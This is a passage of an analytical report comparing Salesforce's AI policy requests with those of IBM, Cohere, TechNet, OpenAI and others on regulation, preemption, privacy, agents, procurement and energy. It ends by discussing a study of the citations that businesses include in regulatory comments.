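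Salesforce has since moved further into defence. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that the company planned to supply newly authorised agents across the Department of Defense through Missionforce, a national security unit it set up in 2025. The Army's Human Resources Command was one of the first customers.

Personnel work is compatible with Salesforce's AI use policy. In its 2025 disclosure to the OECD, the company said that under this policy its generative AI tools are "not intended" for high-risk uses that could cause death or serious injury, including through warfare. The limit will be harder to apply if military customers use agents for work closer to combat. For example, an agent that schedules equipment repairs harms nobody directly, but it could help decide which units are ready to fight.

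## How did Salesforce's requests differ from those of other companies?

Salesforce wanted much the same AI rules as other companies that sell AI to organisations. It stood out for its attention to AI agents and its long campaign for a federal privacy law. IBM, Google, OpenAI and the trade association TechNet asked the White House to override state AI laws, something Salesforce did not do in its policy papers.

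Some of this contrast arises because the documents had different audiences. Salesforce wrote its papers for governments in general, most of which have no state AI laws to override. The other companies were addressing the Trump administration and tailored their filings to it. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) predicted that permissive rules would bring a "flourishing American Golden Age". Cohere (2025), which builds language models for businesses, credited Trump with an executive order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed. Salesforce may also have tailored its filing to the administration.

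Two trade associations also responded. TechNet (2025) represents technology companies of all sizes, and BSA represents business software companies. Whether Salesforce belonged to either in March 2025 is unconfirmed, and members don't necessarily support everything their association files.

| | Salesforce's papers | IBM | Cohere | TechNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI rules** | Duties for high-risk uses, mostly on deployers | Light rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary impact assessments | Existing agencies clarify existing law first; no blanket licensing of models | Existing law first; new rules only where it leaves gaps |
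| **State AI laws** | No request for preemption | A federal law that preempts them | A federal approach led by existing agencies; no explicit request for preemption | Federal preemption, and a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models |
| **Privacy** | A comprehensive federal law | Not among its priorities | Existing law, with gaps filled as needed | A comprehensive federal standard that preempts state laws |
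| **AI agents** | Disclosure, staff training and common standards | No separate rules | No separate rules | No separate rules |
| **Government use** | Adopt agents and train staff | Buy AI through shared commercial platforms | Run pilots and make it easier for startups to sell | Speed up security approval and buy in smaller parts |

### How much new law?

These companies agreed that rules should be strictest for the uses of AI that could do the most harm, but they disagreed about how much new law that requires.

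Under Salesforce's 2024 proposal, a retailer that uses an AI agent to screen job applicants would have to assess the model, tell applicants about it and have a person make the final decision. IBM proposed regulating "consequential decisions" only for uses that the law specifically lists, so the retailer would be covered only if hiring were listed. IBM also wanted impact assessments and bias testing to be voluntary, and opposed mandatory audits by outsiders. A retailer that suspects its agent is biased has little reason to test it voluntarily. IBM did suggest one requirement for developers, disclosing the datasets they use to train a model.

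Cohere wanted the agencies that already regulate each industry to explain how existing law applies before anyone wrote new rules. A retailer, for example, might then receive guidance on discrimination law but no new duties. Google similarly asked for "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

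Cohere distinguished enterprise AI from consumer AI, as Salesforce had done ten months earlier. It argued that policymakers had focused on speculative risks from consumer models, and that "enterprise risks are different". But Cohere treated the distinction as one of several factors. It wanted regulators to consider who can use a system, what they use it for and where it runs, and to prioritize systems that influence consequential decisions. An agent that rejects mortgage applications would therefore get close attention even though it is an enterprise product.

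### Different kinds of preemption

Most of the largest technology companies wanted a single federal approach, according to *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation* by the law firm Fisher Phillips. They differed on what that meant, and the differences matter for Salesforce's customers.

IBM wanted Congress to pass an AI law that would broadly preempt state AI legislation. It would accept some federal safeguards, such as training data transparency, where existing law has gaps. Such a statute could displace Colorado's law on automated decisions, so the retailer would have one set of rules. The rejected applicant would keep her right to an explanation and a human review only if Congress put those rights in the new law, and IBM did not ask for them.

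TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models, until the country adopts national standards. This would help companies like OpenAI and Google but do little for the retailer, because Colorado regulates how employers use AI, not how developers train it. TechNet also wanted to let states deal with high-risk consumer products where no existing rule applies.

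OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would work with the federal government on national security and get relief from state laws in return. The Hill reported that OpenAI described its overall aim as the "freedom to innovate". TechNet suggested a similar exchange alongside its proposed moratorium. Companies and the government would share information about security threats and agree on federal guardrails that would preempt "restrictive" state rules.

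Such an exchange would still require Congress to act, because a voluntary agreement between companies and federal officials cannot override state law by itself. The two sides of the exchange also concern different people, since testing whether a model could help weapons makers does not help a job applicant who loses the right to an explanation.

TechNet supported its case by noting that state legislators had introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024. Most bills never become law, so the figure overstates how many rules companies have to follow. Cohere argued more specifically that startups cannot keep up with dozens of different definitions and standards. This burden is real, and it is heaviest for companies with few lawyers. The argument is weaker coming from a company the size of Salesforce or IBM, though their smaller customers could make it too.

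BSA's summary of its filing doesn't mention state laws. The association has since published guidance on the subject, which MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* describes as a call for a precise approach. BSA's members include Microsoft, a major supplier of business software, and OpenAI. Companies with such different products may find it easier to agree that preemption should be precise than on which laws it should cover.

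### Privacy law

TechNet was closest to Salesforce on privacy. It asked for a comprehensive federal standard, preferably an act of Congress that expressly preempts state laws. It argued that the standard would build trust in AI and help developers understand their liability when they handle large datasets.

TechNet also opposed restrictions on processing the public data that developers need to train models. Public data often includes information about people, so a strong privacy law could impose such restrictions. In 2024 Salesforce wanted companies to keep personal data only for its original purpose. A developer that collects people's old forum posts to train a model would struggle to meet that standard.

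IBM did not include a privacy law among the four priorities it gave the White House, and Cohere preferred to rely on existing privacy and consumer protection law. Salesforce's interest in a privacy law therefore wasn't typical of enterprise suppliers.

### Agents and government purchasing

Other companies said little about rules for AI agents in early 2025. Cohere mentioned its agent platform, North, as an example of its work. IBM recommended AI assistants to help federal employees with tasks such as payroll and benefits. Salesforce addressed questions that neither company covered, including how agents from different organisations should interact.

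The other companies were far more specific about government purchasing than Salesforce was in its papers. IBM wanted agencies to replace their ageing custom systems with shared commercial platforms for work such as human resources and payments. The idea came from a 2019 memorandum from the first Trump administration. Suppliers had already built AI into many of these platforms, so agencies could start using it without buying and installing a separate product. The supplier would also pay for updates. But many agencies would come to depend on the same few companies.

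Cohere warned against this kind of dependence. It argued that purchasing rules favour established vendors, and asked agencies to require that products from different suppliers work together. It also wanted agencies to be able to start some pilot projects with products that met industry standards but did not yet have full certification. That would help a startup that lacks the money to wait a year for approval, but the agency would take on more of the risk.

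TechNet focused on security approval for cloud services. It proposed that suppliers meet FedRAMP's continuous monitoring requirements before full accreditation. It wrote, without giving a source, that this would shorten deployment by an average of 12 months.

IBM's plan would probably strengthen Salesforce's position, because Salesforce software was already among the most widely licensed in the federal government. Cohere's proposal would make it easier for an agency to connect another company's AI agent to records it keeps in Salesforce. Faster security approval would have helped Salesforce in March 2025, but after its agents received FedRAMP High authorisation in June, faster approval would have helped competitors catch up.

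### Energy, export controls, copyright and open models

Many respondents wrote more about subjects that were not among the main requests in Salesforce's white papers. The American Action Forum, a think tank, found in *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that export controls, infrastructure and intellectual property came up repeatedly across organisations.

On energy, TechNet asked for faster permits for power lines and data centres, more nuclear power, and special zones for AI infrastructure. It cited an estimate that training a leading model would take around five gigawatts of power within five years. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported that OpenAI linked energy to competition with China. Salesforce focused on demand. With Carnegie Mellon University, Cohere and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, it launched the AI Energy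 Score, which compared the energy efficiency of 166 models when running. The score can help customers choose a more efficient model, but it does not speed up data centres' connection to the grid.

IBM wanted export controls to apply to hardware and not to software or model weights. It suggested limiting how many advanced chips certain countries could run together in one data centre. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips. Most of the export control recommendations in IFP's count also favoured stronger or more effective controls, although many respondents wanted fewer burdens on American exporters.

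IBM, Cohere, TechNet and BSA defended developers' ability to train models on copyrighted work. Axios reported that Google asked more generally for data to remain accessible for AI training. BSA also wanted copyright protection for AI output that involves enough human creativity, and for software that contains AI output. This matters to business software companies because their programmers increasingly work with AI. The shared support for training on copyrighted work contrasts with the thousands of responses from individuals worried about artists.

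IBM put open models first. It argued that publishing a model's weights lets more people find its flaws and build on it. It also cited a RAND study from early 2024, which found that the models of the time gave no real help to someone planning a biological attack. That result may not hold for later, more capable models, and a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Cohere asked the government not to favour either open or closed models in its contracts. Salesforce (2024) told Canada's Competition Bureau that it was committed to "open, interoperable" AI systems, but this general commitment does not specify whether developers should publish model weights.

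Anthropic wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks. TechNet wanted agencies to give preference in contracts to companies that implement AI responsibly, including those that already had testing agreements with the government. Cohere, by contrast, wanted government AI institutes to give as much attention to practical problems, such as discrimination and cybersecurity, as to speculative ones. Salesforce's papers are closer to Cohere's view because they deal mainly with how organisations use AI.

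### How far business models explain the differences

A company's products explain many of its requests. OpenAI and Google train very large models, so they need electricity, chips and data. IBM publishes open models and sells services to companies that use them. Cohere was founded in 2019 and wants government work that older suppliers already have. Salesforce often connects its customers to other companies' models, so power and chip costs affect it mainly through the prices it pays for those models.

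IFP's analysis similarly found that frontier developers wrote mostly about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid civil rights, ethical questions and the evidence that AI is risky. Other AI companies wrote mainly about how the government buys AI and how the technology affects markets.

Salesforce only partly fits IFP's description of other AI companies. It promoted government use of agents and their potential for economic growth, but it also wrote about human rights and privacy, which are closer to the concerns IFP found among advocacy organisations. Cohere fits the description better, even though it develops its own models. IFP's findings describe tendencies within groups, so some exceptions are expected.

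The most surprising omission from Salesforce's papers is any detailed request about how federal agencies buy AI, since the company sells to them. Salesforce may have saved those requests for the filing. It may also have had less to complain about, if Cohere was right that the existing procurement rules favour established vendors.

Business models explain less about the companies' requests on privacy and state laws. IBM also handles its customers' data, but it left privacy law out of its priorities. Both companies' customers face differing state AI laws, so Salesforce had a similar reason to ask for preemption. It had earlier supported privacy bills that would have overridden state laws, so the simplest explanation for why it didn't ask is that its papers had an international audience.

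### What evidence did companies offer?

Companies often call for evidence-based policy, but their own comments to regulators contain relatively few citations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied responses to 40 proposals and requests for information on AI issued by ten federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, duplicates and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 4,813 passages they had labelled by hand. They compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

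Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

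Tran and colleagues concluded there was little sign of businesses using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the press and congressional hearings, which the study didn't measure. It also didn't examine whether citations supported the claims attached to them, so a comment with many citations isn't necessarily well argued.

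Almost all the links in Cohere's Action Plan filing go to its own products, papers and posts. The one exception is a page by federal auditors on outdated government computer systems. IBM cited a research paper, a government report and the RAND study, all in support of open models. TechNet cited two market research firms on the AI industry's size and economic effect, but no peer-reviewed research.

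Salesforce also relied on its own material. Eric Loeb, its head of government affairs, cited a Salesforce survey of the public to support the case for AI agents in government. The company's disclosure to the OECD links to a research paper as well as to Salesforce's policies. In May 2025, two months after the RFI closed, Salesforce's researchers published more useful evidence from their CRMArena-Pro tests of AI agents.
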